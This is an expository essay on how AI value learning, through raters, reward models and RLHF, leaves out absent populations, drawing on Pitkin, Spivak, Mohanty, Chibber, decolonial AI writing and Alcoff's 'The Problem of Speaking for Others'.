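# Representing absent populations in AI value learning

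## How AI systems learn values, and whose values are missing

Value learning methods use people's choices, ratings, words or behaviour to give an AI system a model of what those people want. Developers use these methods because nobody can write out in advance what a system should do in every situation. Value learning is part of the larger aim of value alignment, which *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes as the effort to align AI technologies with human ethical and societal standards. The best-known systems built this way are chatbots, which run on large language models. Developers first train these models to predict how a text continues, then adjust them until their answers suit the people who judge them.

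Far fewer people supply the judgements that AI systems learn from than are affected by those systems. An absent population is a group that a system affects but whose members neither helped design it nor supplied any of those judgements. A developer who wants the system to respect that group's values has to ask its members or find someone to speak for them, and then show that the result is more than a guess.

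AI systems seldom learn values in the ordinary sense of the word. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe the task as identifying the values at stake, estimating how much weight people give them, and aggregating the estimates. Most work on language models instead treats what people choose as what they value. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 highly cited alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 82% used preferences as a substitute for values, while 79% never explained what they meant by values. Li gives reasons to doubt that choices reveal values, since people choose on bad information, trade one value against another, or adapt their wishes to what their circumstances allow. Adaptation is a particular worry with poor or excluded groups, whose members may have learned to ask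 for little.

### Where people enter

AI systems first learn values from the people who wrote their training text. Developers scrape most of this text from the web. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) point out that scraping misses people with little or no internet access and communities for which producing written text is a major challenge. A people whose language has no written form may appear in the data only through what outsiders wrote about them.

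Models next learn from raters. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees a request with two or more candidate answers and picks the best. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which examines the public documentation of six model families, describes the procedure for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each request, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded up to 36 comparisons. Raters are typically crowd workers, though according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Other people supply ratings without having signed up as raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows ordinary users two replies and asks which they prefer, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human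 Feedback* (2025) treats this practice as a likely source of future training data. Anthropic first trained its early scoring models on the votes that Reddit and Stack Exchange readers had given to posts.

Developers may also write principles in plain language, sometimes called a constitution, and have a model judge answers against them. Chalkidis concludes that development teams most likely chose the objectives in all six families, and that nearly all of these objectives come down to being helpful, harmless and honest. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a principle such as "be helpful" doesn't define what helpfulness entails or how it relates to harm, so whoever or whatever applies the principle has to decide. This problem has become more important as model-generated data has replaced human ratings, because this shifts influence from a pool of raters to the few people who wrote the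 principles.

Testers probe the system for harmful behaviour. Anthropic had crowd workers try to provoke harmful replies and mark the worse of two replies. OpenAI conceded in its GPT-4 documentation that how it recruited researchers probably favoured the risks that concern academics and AI firms. Testing is likely to miss harms that no tester thinks to look for.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to score answers, and its scores then steer the training of the AI system. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For two answers x and y with scores r(x) and r(y),

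P(x preferred to y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. If x scores 2 points more than y, x wins about 88% of the time. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amounts to logistic regression on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change any predicted choice, so a score does not measure an absolute amount of value. Where many raters have compared the same two answers and a share p of them chose x, the best-fitting gap between x's score and y's is ln(p/(1 − p)).

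Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job far from their ageing parents. Answer x recommends the job and answer y recommends staying. Nine tenths of people prefer x 80% of the time, and the remaining tenth prefer it 10% of the time. The gap between the scores a model learns for the two answers depends on whose preferences are in the data.

| Whose choices the data contain | Share of choices for x | Fitted gap r(x) − r(y) |
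|---|---|---|
| The majority alone | 80% | 1.39 |
| Both groups, in proportion | 73% | 0.99 |
| The minority alone | 10% | −2.20 |

The 73% is the average rate at which the majority and minority choose x, weighted by their shares of the data (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10), in line with the mixture formula in *MiCRo* (2025), a paper on preference learning for mixed populations. When the minority is absent, the score gap of 1.39 doesn't reveal any disagreement between groups, and the 20% of choices that went to y look like ordinary wavering. Including the minority in proportion to its size reduces the gap to 0.99, but x still scores higher. Training therefore still pushes the system towards x for every user, including people who would reject it nine times in ten. With these preferences, the minority would have to make up more than three sevenths of the data (about 43%) before y scored higher than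 x.

Even when a minority is among the raters, its disagreement may not be visible in the data. A 73% share for x can come from a population in which everybody leans mildly towards x, or from one in which 73% of people always choose x and 27% never do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed pool cannot identify the types of rater in it, and that doing so requires raters to rank three or more answers. A developer who had recorded each rater's group could fit the minority separately and find its score of −2.20. But *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) states that real datasets pool anonymous raters with very different tastes and values, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public datasets rarely include detailed demographics. Most newer methods that don't use a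 separate reward model still assume a single score for everybody. A developer who had both scores would still need a rule for combining them.

The example also assumes that each choice expresses a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no settled opinion and produce one on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a reply was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out inconsistent raters needs some care with unfamiliar groups, because people also look inconsistent when they read a question differently from the person who wrote it. The filter could then discard the raters a developer had sought out.

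### Who rates and who builds

The most detailed public figures on commercial raters are several years old. InstructGPT learned from 40 English-speaking contractors. Of these, 53% lived in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a degree. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. Chalkidis found no comparable information for any later model in the six families up to September 2025, so people outside the companies cannot tell whether the pools have become more varied.

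Where raters live also does not determine whose values the data reflect. Most of the InstructGPT raters lived outside the West, but OpenAI selected them partly for their agreement with its own researchers and gave them guidelines to apply. Raters in South-East Asia did much of the work, applying a standard set largely in California. Some research projects instead ask people for their own opinions, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) did with 3,603 people in five countries.

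Research practice is similarly narrow. A 2018 survey cited by Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues found that 75% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, long a common source of raters, were in the United States and 16% were in India. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used 61 evaluators to compare answers to moral dilemmas. All of them had a university degree, and 59% were British or American. In the sample of papers that Smart and colleagues read, 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. They also report that 77% of the papers using human raters didn't say how many they used, though this figure is rough because their annotators agreed on that question only 64% of the time.

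Model development is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 notable models in 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count comes from a hand-curated list and is not exhaustive. Companies produced 91.6% of the year's notable models. Women make up less than a third of AI authors and inventors in each of the 21 countries for which the index gives a gender breakdown, but those countries do not include China or any country in Africa.

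Some evidence suggests that the gap also appears in models' judgments. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared how models and human annotators from ten demographic groups labelled posts for content moderation, which separates acceptable posts from unacceptable ones. On three datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. This pattern fits the figures on raters and builders, but we cannot tell from it whether the text, the ratings or the rules are the cause.

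### Four kinds of absence

People can be missing from a system's data because nobody asked them, they are hard to reach, they refused, or they cannot answer. Each kind of absence calls for a different response.

Many absent people could be consulted now, given the money and a decision to ask them. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' outputs are, researchers collected 31,250 judgements from paid online participants, accepting only those whose first and primary language was English. This is a reasonable quality screen for English texts, but it excludes everyone who learned English as a second language. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) discuss a higher-stakes case, the algorithms that child-welfare agencies use to help decide where to place children. They warn against designing these systems without caseworkers, foster families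 and foster youth, whom the agencies already know by name.

Some people are hard to reach because they lack an internet connection, do not speak the language of the questions, or cannot answer safely. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are offline, and that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones. An online panel in a low-income country therefore draws on about a third of the population. That third is disproportionately urban, since worldwide 82% of city residents are online, compared with 63% of rural ones. Language can exclude people who are online if the questions are not in a language they speak. Someone who faces prison for an honest answer about religion or sexuality may not respond, even if they own a phone and speak fluent English. They may also give a false answer,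 which does more damage than no answer because it enters the data as a preference.

Ordinary comparison data does not record refusals. A rater chooses x or y, or sometimes declares a tie, but a person who declines to take part adds no row, so a group that refused looks the same as a group that nobody approached. Members of a group that refused may distrust the company, believe that the system should not exist, or regard the knowledge in question as closed to outsiders. Higher pay does not address any of these objections, and a developer who estimates the group's views anyway overrides its refusal.

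Future generations, infants and people with advanced dementia cannot answer questions about their values, however much is spent on recruitment. Every statement of what people not yet born will value comes from somebody else, and nobody can check it with the people it describes.

### Three senses of representation

Anyone who fills one of these gaps claims to represent the missing group. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of "represent" in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), and three are directly relevant to AI. In authorized representation, the group grants the representative standing, as voters do in an election. In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the group, as a survey sample does when its ages, sexes and regions match the population's. In substantive representation, the representative acts in the group's interest and responds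 to its wishes.

A group is often represented in one of these senses but not in another. A pool of raters that matched the world's population in every recorded trait would represent humanity descriptively, even though nobody had authorized its members to speak for anyone. The company's instructions could also keep the raters from serving the interests of people like themselves. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies an old dispute about substantive representation to AI systems that decide or advise on people's behalf. A delegate does what the constituents would do, while a trustee follows their own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would follow his own judgement. Members of a group that can be consulted can at least say which kind of representative they want. Future generations cannot authorize anyone, and their traits are too uncertain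 for anyone to match, so they are left with trustees they did not choose.

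## The postcolonial critique of representing the oppressed

Postcolonial theory studies how colonial rule shaped knowledge and power, and how those effects outlasted it. The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak made the field's best-known argument about representation in *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988). Pitkin's distinctions describe what a representative might owe a group, while Spivak is concerned with an earlier stage, when someone forms a picture of the group and presents it as the group's own voice.

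"Subaltern" is an old word for a junior army officer. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci applied it to subordinate classes, and in the 1980s the historians of the Subaltern Studies group used it for Indians outside the colonial-era elites. Spivak uses it more narrowly, for someone so cut off from institutions that nobody treats what they say as speech that counts. Her examples include illiterate peasants, tribal communities and the poorest city dwellers. In an interview quoted in an Emory University guide to her work, she said that the working class is oppressed but not subaltern. A student who faces discrimination on campus is not subaltern either, since that student can use the institution's own language to complain.

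### The conversation Spivak attacks

Spivak criticises a conversation between the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, published as *Intellectuals and Power* (Foucault and Deleuze, 1972). Foucault had organised an information group on prisons, intended to let prisoners speak for themselves. Deleuze credited him with teaching "the indignity of speaking for others" and said that representation no longer existed, only action. Foucault added that the masses knew the truth far better than intellectuals did and could express it, but that a system of power blocked and invalidated what they knew. He counted intellectuals among the agents of that system.

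The position is appealing because prisoners know things about prison that administrators and reformers do not. But Spivak thinks its modesty hides how much the intellectuals contribute. Someone had to organise the group and publicise what the prisoners said, and two famous philosophers then explained why it mattered. She points out that the intellectuals in the conversation are named, while the people they admire appear as "a Maoist" or "the workers' struggle".

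Spivak also doubts that oppressed people always see their interests clearly. Deleuze explains popular support for harmful regimes by arguing that interest follows desire. Spivak replies that he leaves out ideology, the process by which institutions shape what people want and believe. Li similarly worries that people adapt their wishes to their circumstances. Spivak also accuses Deleuze and Foucault of generalising from wealthy countries. A French prisoner with a grievance had newspapers and a public that might recognise it as political, while a landless labourer in Bengal might have neither.

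### Proxy and portrait

The English word "represent" covers two activities for which German has separate verbs. *Vertreten* means to act in someone's place, as a lawyer does, and *darstellen* means to depict, as a painter does. Spivak describes this as the contrast between a proxy and a portrait.

She develops it from a passage about French peasants in Marx's *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Napoleon*. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte won the presidency in 1848 with the peasants' support and seized full power three years later. Marx attributes this support to how the peasants lived. Each family farmed its own plot, consumed most of what it produced and had little contact with other families. Millions of them shared the same conditions and opponents, so in one sense they formed a class, but in another they did not, because they had no organisation to press their common interests. Marx concludes,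 "They cannot represent themselves, they must be represented." His verb for "represent" is *vertreten*, and he adds that such a representative must also appear as the peasants' master.

Bonaparte became the peasants' proxy because of how they pictured him. He bore the name Napoleon, and many peasants believed that a man of that name would restore their glory. He also portrayed the peasants selectively. According to Marx, Bonaparte represented conservative peasants who wanted to keep their smallholdings, not those who wanted to overthrow the old order. Some peasants who had voted for him later took up arms against his coup. In Pitkin's terms, the peasants had authorized Bonaparte, but he failed to represent them substantively, since debt and taxes were ruining the smallholdings he had promised to protect.

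Spivak accuses Deleuze of sliding between two meanings of "representation": speaking for people as their proxy and portraying them. Deleuze says theory is a kind of action, so the theorist speaks for nobody. At most this shows that the theorist isn't a proxy. But Deleuze drops the word "representation" altogether, which makes it seem that the theorist isn't portraying anyone either. A claim such as "the masses know perfectly well" then passes for a plain report, although it comes from someone with an education, a position and interests of his own. As Spivak puts it, "representing them, the intellectuals represent themselves as transparent." Listeners then give the report the authority of a spokesperson's statement without asking who chose the speaker.

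An aid worker might tell a donor that she doesn't speak for the villagers and only passes on what they want. But she has chosen which villagers to ask, translated their answers and left out some complaints. If the donor then pays for a well because of her account, she has acted as the villagers' proxy, even though she disclaimed that role. Had she claimed to speak for the village, the donor could at least have asked who authorized her to do so.

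Spivak doesn't think anyone can fully separate acting for people from depicting them. A proxy needs some picture of the people she acts for, and others can always use such a picture to justify acting on those people's behalf. Spivak objects to treating the two as one activity, because then nobody has to answer for either.

### Epistemic violence and the burning of widows

Foucault used "episteme" for the framework that determines which statements a society will consider as possible knowledge. Spivak calls it "epistemic violence" when colonizers overthrow a people's framework and impose one in which that people appear mainly as the colonizers' opposite. The colonized can still talk afterwards, but officials and scholars no longer treat what they say in their own terms as knowledge.

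Her example is the British codification of Hindu law. In the late eighteenth century this law drew on four sources: what people had heard through revelation, what they remembered, what they learned from others and what they did in their dealings with one another. Legal practitioners were not always sure whether these made up a body of law or were four ways of settling a dispute. The British, working with learned Brahmans, turned them into a more uniform code. In 1835 the colonial official Thomas Macaulay also proposed educating a class of Indians to have English tastes and opinions and to interpret between the government and the millions it ruled.

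Spivak's main example is sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's pyre, which Britain outlawed in India in 1829. She sums up the British justification as "White men are saving brown women from brown men". Indian defenders of the practice answered that the women wanted to die. Both sides claimed to know what widows wanted, but Spivak found no testimony from the widows, and little about them in the East India Company's police reports beyond their misspelled names.

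A widow could not settle the matter by her choice either, because each side interpreted it differently. Admirers took her decision to burn as proof of free will, and religious rules prescribed a penance if she turned back. British officials, whose police supervised burnings, saw turning back as the real free choice. Relatives could also gain from her death, because in Bengal, where sati was common, a widow without sons could inherit her husband's rights in the family property. The historian P. V. Kane, whom Spivak quotes, thought this must often have led relatives to press a grieving widow to die.

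Spivak calls the abolition of sati (widow-burning) admirable. In *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, a collection on Spivak's essay and its influence, Morris (2010) counts the idea that she was excusing the practice among the worst misreadings of her work. According to Electrostani's *"Can the Subaltern Speak?" in Plain English*, later historical and ethnographic research largely supports Spivak's claim that the debate over sati marginalised the women's own voices.

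### Bhubaneswari Bhaduri

The essay ends with a case Spivak knew through her family. In 1926 Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, aged sixteen or seventeen, hanged herself in her father's flat in North Calcutta. People might have suspected an illicit pregnancy, but she was menstruating. Nearly ten years later it emerged that she had belonged to an armed group fighting for Indian independence, and had killed herself when she could not carry out an assassination entrusted to her. Spivak (1999), in *A Critique of Postcolonial Reason*, adds that the evidence was in a letter Bhubaneswari had left for her elder sister. On Spivak's account, Bhubaneswari had waited for her period because she knew people would blame a love affair.

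Spivak asked a Bengali philosopher to make initial enquiries about Bhubaneswari's death. The philosopher wondered why Spivak cared about "the hapless Bhubaneswari" when her two sisters had led such full lives, and reported that the nieces put the death down to illicit love. Bhubaneswari had tried to rule out that explanation and had left both physical evidence and a letter, yet within fifty years members of her own family were repeating it.

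Spivak concluded that "the subaltern cannot speak." She later described speaking as a transaction between speaker and listener, so a subaltern can say something and still fail to speak if the listener hears only the story he already expected. Collecting statements from an absent group's members is therefore not enough to represent the group, because whoever interprets the statements can still turn them into a stock explanation.

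One death cannot establish a general thesis, and Bhubaneswari is an awkward example of a subaltern because she was middle class and had links to a national movement. Spivak agrees that she was not a "true" subaltern. Still, if a woman who could write to her sister could not make her family remember why she died, an illiterate labourer has even less chance of being heard through a colonial archive. But this doesn't show that nobody in the labourer's position is ever heard.

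### Spivak's revision

By 1999 Spivak regretted writing that the subaltern cannot speak. She called it "an inadvisable remark" and explained that she had written it in despair at the response of Bhubaneswari's family. The critic Abena Busia had objected that Bhubaneswari had spoken in some way, since Spivak could read her case. Spivak agreed that all speech depends on someone else to decipher it, but she warned against equating a scholar's interpretation, made many years later inside a university, with the subaltern's speaking.

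In the revision, Spivak also says that members of a subaltern group begin to leave subalternity behind when they gain a line of communication to the institutions of citizenship, which is "absolutely to be desired". Becoming a voter is one example, although she suspects that governments and companies also use the vote to make globalization look legitimate. In the interviews quoted by Emory University, she rejects giving the subaltern a voice and says that the task is to work against subalternity. This is a higher standard than accurate description, because a group could be described perfectly while its members remained as cut off as before.

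People who gain access may not bring others' concerns with them. Bhubaneswari's great-grandniece became an executive at a transnational company based in the United States. Spivak expected the great-grandniece's background to make her useful in the South Asian market, and told an elderly relative that Bhubaneswari had "hanged herself in vain". A company looking for someone to represent Bengali women might well choose the great-grandniece, even though she would not share Bhubaneswari's cause.

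### Strategic essentialism and the "Third World woman"

Essentialism means treating a social label as if it determined what the people it describes think. The Subaltern Studies historians risked essentialism when they tried to recover the consciousness of Indian peasants. In *Subaltern Studies* (1985), Spivak pointed out that their evidence came from elite documents and from the records of officials who had put down revolts. She thought the peasants' own view could be no more than a "theoretical fiction" that gave historians a reason to read those records differently.

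The fiction of a single "peasants' view" could still be useful, because it helped the historians challenge accounts in which British administrators and Indian leaders had made the nation on their own. Spivak called this "a strategic use of positivist essentialism in a scrupulously visible political interest". In other words, people may speak as if a group had a single mind if they have a political purpose, state it openly and remember that they are simplifying. She kept the idea but later gave up the phrase because people were using it to justify essentialism and ignoring the strategy.

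The sociologist Chandra Talpade Mohanty found a less deliberate essentialism in Western feminist scholarship. In "Under Western Eyes" (1984), she examined a series of books about women in the Third World and argued that many assumed women were a group with the same interests before looking at how class, religion or history divided them. These books produced an "average Third World woman" who was poor, uneducated, bound by tradition and a victim. This portrait also flattered the Western feminists who created it by implying that Western women were educated, modern and in control of their lives.

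Mohanty was especially critical of proof by counting, in which an author might note that women wear the veil in many countries and conclude that women are oppressed in all of them. She answered with two cases from Iran. During the 1979 revolution, some middle-class women put on the veil in solidarity with working-class women. After the revolution, the state forced women to wear it. The two cases would look identical in a dataset that recorded only whether a woman wore a veil.

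Mohanty's remedy was better research. She praised Maria Mies's study of lace makers in Narsapur, India, which traced how a particular industry and a particular ideal of the housewife combined to exploit the women. Mohanty gives researchers more practical guidance than Spivak does, because a description that starts from local detail can be more accurate than one that starts from a label. But she did not avoid general labels herself. *Hotfooting Around Essentialism*, a dissertation on feminists of colour, includes both her and Spivak among writers who use strategic essentialism.

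### Does every attempt at representation fail?

Read literally, Spivak's conclusion seems to rule out any successful representation of subalterns. It is also nearly true by definition, because if a subaltern is someone whose speech isn't received, then subalterns cannot speak in the sense of being heard. Spivak denies that this is a "mere tautology", but the definition doesn't settle which people are in this position. That is a factual question, and the answer can change when a school opens or a court starts to accept testimony in another language.

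Spivak's text supports a more limited conclusion. She writes that the intellectual's solution "is not to abstain from representation", and she welcomes efforts by historians and anthropologists to recover information about people whom the records ignore. In *Subaltern Studies*, she praises deconstruction, the method of reading that she took from Jacques Derrida, for questioning the investigator's authority "without paralyzing him". Refusing to represent anyone would also be convenient for the representer, since it would remove the risk of being wrong. Such retreat is a central topic of Linda Alcoff's later essay "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991).

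Spivak mainly criticizes those who hide their own part in representing others, but disclosing it isn't enough. In a revised opening to *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, she writes that she tries to show how precarious her own position is and that "such gestures can never suffice". A researcher who begins by listing her nationality, class and funding tells readers whom to question, but doesn't give the people she describes any way to question her.

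When two people describe a group differently and are equally open about themselves, Spivak's argument offers little help in choosing between their descriptions. One might be much closer to what the group's members believe, but she gives no test for telling which. Mohanty's attention to local detail helps somewhat, but anyone representing a group also needs some evidence about it that doesn't depend entirely on their own interpretation.

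### Vivek Chibber's objection

In *Postcolonial Theory and the Specter of Capital* (2013), the sociologist Vivek Chibber criticised three members of the Subaltern Studies group, Ranajit Guha, Partha Chatterjee and Dipesh Chakrabarty. On his reading, they held that Indian peasants and workers acted out of communal or religious loyalties which Western theories of interest could not explain. Chibber replied that people everywhere have an interest in their physical well-being and in resisting those who threaten it, and that culture affects how they pursue this interest but does not remove it. He added that denying this would revive the colonial belief that people in the East have a different kind of mind.

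If Chibber is right, a representer knows before asking anyone in an absent group that its members almost certainly don't want to starve or be beaten. Chatterjee disputed Chibber's historical evidence in 2013, replying that he had misread the Subaltern Studies group's arguments about colonial India. Chibber's objection also applies less fully to Spivak, because some of his evidence concerns factory workers, whom her definition of the subaltern excludes. She doesn't deny that outsiders can identify people's interests. She criticises Deleuze for having no theory of interests, and she accepts Marx's view that the peasants shared interests they were unable to press.

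Spivak's own example of widow burning shows both the strength and the limits of Chibber's argument. Nobody needed a widow's testimony to know that burning was bad for her, and a universal interest in staying alive was reason enough to ban the practice. But the authorities could not learn from that interest how widows wanted to live. The general religious rule required a widow to live in celibacy and austerity for the rest of her life. Spivak says that this rule was hardly ever debated, either among Hindus or between Hindus and the British, and she considers the lack of debate more significant than the dispute over burning. Universal interests can set a minimum standard for how a system treats an absent group, but they don't cover most of what the group values.

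### From colonial rule to AI

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applies postcolonial and decolonial thought to AI research. It uses "coloniality" to mean the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and it compares technology companies to the metropoles that once governed colonies. It argues that aligning an AI system with human values raises the question of whose values the system represents and who has the power to build them in.

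Some of their examples concern experiments on people who had little say in them. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. Other examples concern who sets the rules. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows that they believed did not reflect their priorities. Governments can refuse publicly in this way, but a Kenyan voter whose data a foreign firm is using has no comparable way to decline.

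Mohamed and colleagues list "speaking for the oppressed" among the pitfalls of decolonial theory itself. They propose "reverse tutelage", in which those at the centre learn from those at the margins through dialogue, documentation and joint design. Their most concrete case is a system that scores comments for toxicity. Affected users exposed its limitations, and the developers documented improvements in later releases. The users' objections reached someone who could change the system, which is the kind of access Spivak wants. The paper doesn't explain how to turn its tactics into a training procedure, and it doesn't test whether they produce better systems. Two of its three authors worked at DeepMind, so they wrote from inside one of the metropoles they describe.

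Later writers extended the argument to AI. In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane warned that imported AI systems carry their makers' values and can crowd out local technology. Rachel Adams, in "Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?" (2021), argued that decolonizing AI means undoing the racial and colonial logic behind it, and that more inclusive ethics guidelines would not do this. In 2024, Kush Varshney turned the critique into a design proposal for alignment.

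Spivak's distinction between portrait and proxy applies directly to reward models, because a single score is both a portrait of the raters' preferences and a proxy for everyone the system affects. Nobody has to ask those people whether they accept the portrait as a basis for acting on their behalf. When a language model is told to answer as a Bengali peasant woman, the representer is even harder to see than in Foucault and Deleuze, because the answer is in the first person. It looks like her testimony, and the reader doesn't see the developer who chose the label, the question and the training text.

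Developers therefore need to test the two roles separately. They can test the portrait by comparing the model's predictions with what members of the group say. The model's right to act as a proxy depends on whether the group agreed to the arrangement and can end it, not on how accurate its predictions are.

Bhubaneswari's case suggests that even the test of the portrait can mislead. A model trained on what people in Calcutta usually said about young women's suicides would probably have attributed hers to a love affair. If a developer had checked this answer with her nieces, they would have agreed.

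## Deciding whether to speak for a group

Spivak did not think intellectuals could avoid representing others by declining to do so, but she gave no procedure for deciding when someone should speak for a group. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and if so, by what criteria.

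Alcoff begins with three true stories. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote semi-fictional accounts of Native women's lives in the first person, as if she were Native herself. At an international feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to step aside. Nobody questioned her intentions, but the writers said her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed to their request.

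In the next story, Panama's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, annulled an election in 1989. President George H. W. Bush announced that the Panamanian people wanted democracy and wanted Noriega gone, and went on to plan an invasion. In the last story, Alcoff's university invited a prestigious theorist to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism. He told his audience, which included many white women and people of oppressed races and nationalities, that as a white man he could not speak for the feminist and postcolonial perspectives behind the topic. He lectured on architecture instead, and Alcoff does not treat his silence on the original topic as the safe choice.

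### Why the speaker's position matters

Alcoff's argument has two premises. One is that a speaker's social location, such as their race, class, sex or nationality, always bears on the meaning and truth of what they say. She notes that readers took the claim that all writing is political for an original insight when prestigious European philosophers made it, but called it silly or resentful, or ignored it, when it came from writers of oppressed races and nationalities. Alcoff considers good research on a group necessary, but it isn't enough to justify speaking for the group, because listeners will still hear the findings differently depending on who reports them.

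Her other premise is that some locations are dangerous to speak from because they are allied with structures of oppression. Privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have in many cases strengthened the oppression they meant to relieve. Alcoff uses "privilege" to mean a dominant position that leads listeners to presume the speaker is right. A person can be privileged in relation to some people but not others.

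A critic could accept that location affects what people believe and still deny that it affects what is true. Noriega annulled the election no matter who reported it. Alcoff answers by questioning whether truth is a match between statements and a reality free of human interpretation. She prefers a coherence account, in which truth emerges from how the elements of a situation fit together. But nobody needs to settle what truth is before deciding whether to speak for a group, because Alcoff's practical advice requires only the weaker claim that who speaks changes what listeners understand and do next. She also denies that location determines truth, so listeners can't refute a claim simply by pointing to the speaker's race or nationality.

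Like Spivak, Alcoff finds speaking for people hard to separate from describing them, and she doesn't think permission solves the problem. She once asked her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room. Her partner had her permission but still had to interpret what she wanted. Most people who are spoken for have less control than she did, since they can rarely choose or overrule their representative.

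### Speaking only for oneself or one's own group

One option is to speak only for oneself. The philosopher Joyce Trebilcot defended a version of this in "Dyke Methods" (1988). Within her lesbian feminist community, she refused to speak for other women or try to get them to replace their beliefs with hers, because she regarded both as a kind of coercion. Alcoff explains the reasoning this way. Each person can give only a partial account of the world, so a community needs everyone's account, and persuasion may stop another woman from working out her own. Trebilcot did not urge other women to adopt her rule; doing so would have broken it. She also accepted that following the rule everywhere would make feminists less effective politically, so she applied it only within the community.

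Alcoff agrees that speaking for others is sometimes a form of violence, but she doubts that anyone can speak purely for herself, even among friends. She describes support groups for survivors of sexual abuse in which each member was meant to find a truth that applied only to her. A member who says that what happened with her brother was harmless play can badly hurt another who is struggling to hold on to her judgement that her own brother assaulted her, even if the speaker adds a dozen disclaimers.

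Outside such communities, retreating from speaking for others can lead to deaths. Rigoberta Menchú is a K'iche' Maya woman from Guatemala whose parents and brother were among the thousands the army tortured and murdered. She presented her autobiography as the story of all poor Guatemalans, including dozens of Indigenous communities whose languages and customs differed from her own. According to Alcoff, her words helped to publicise the massacres, raise money and put pressure on the Guatemalan and US governments. Menchú also knew the dangers of having others speak for her people. She had learned Spanish so that the K'iche' would no longer depend on translators, some of whom took money from landowners or the government to mistranslate them.

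The anthropologist David Stoll argued in 1999 that parts of Menchú's story were inaccurate and that many Maya peasants had felt caught between the army and the guerrillas. If he is right, she represented them badly in some respects, but they would not necessarily have been better off if she had kept quiet.

Alcoff also suspects that some people retreat from speaking for others because they want to avoid criticism. Only people who already have an audience can choose to withdraw, so Alcoff sees retreat as a use of privilege, even when those who retreat believe they are giving up that privilege.

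A milder rule would let people speak for groups they belong to, but applying it requires deciding who belongs to each group. Whoever decides is already making a claim about the people they include and exclude. Alcoff, who is Panamanian-American, half white Anglo and half Panamanian mestiza, belongs to several groups that conflict with one another, and her membership in each is open to question. It is also unclear whether being a woman is enough to let a white woman speak for all women.

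### Alcoff's four questions and her test by effects

Having rejected both rules, Alcoff asks speakers to examine each case separately. They should first ask why they want to speak, because always being the one who talks often reflects a desire for control. Second, they should work out how their location and context affect what they are saying, preferably with other people who can point out what they miss. Like Spivak, Alcoff thinks announcing one's background isn't enough, because it leaves listeners to work out how that background shaped the claims. Third, speakers should ask to whom they are accountable and whether they are really open to criticism.

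Alcoff's central question is where a speaker's words will go and what effect they will have there. Bush's statement about Noriega repeated, almost word for word, what the Panamanian opposition had been saying. But Alcoff argues that, coming from a US president, it reinforced the view that the United States stood for democracy in Latin America and obscured its part in killing people who had tried to build democratic governments there. If Cameron's books disempowered Native women, they defeated her stated aims and she was right to step aside. Because the theorist retreated, his audience lost the chance to discuss an important subject.

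This test explains how the same sentence can be acceptable from one speaker and harmful from another. It is harder to apply before someone speaks. Alcoff asserts the effects of Bush's speech without giving evidence of how listeners took it, and somebody would have to find out how Cameron's books affected Native authors. She also doesn't settle how to judge an effect once it is known. Her final standard is whether speaking will help to empower oppressed people, and members of the same group may disagree about that. Any verdict also holds only for a particular speaker, audience and moment.

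Alcoff would rather people spoke with others than for them, and she wants hospitals, aid agencies and governments to make such dialogue possible. She defends speaking for others only where it is currently the best option.

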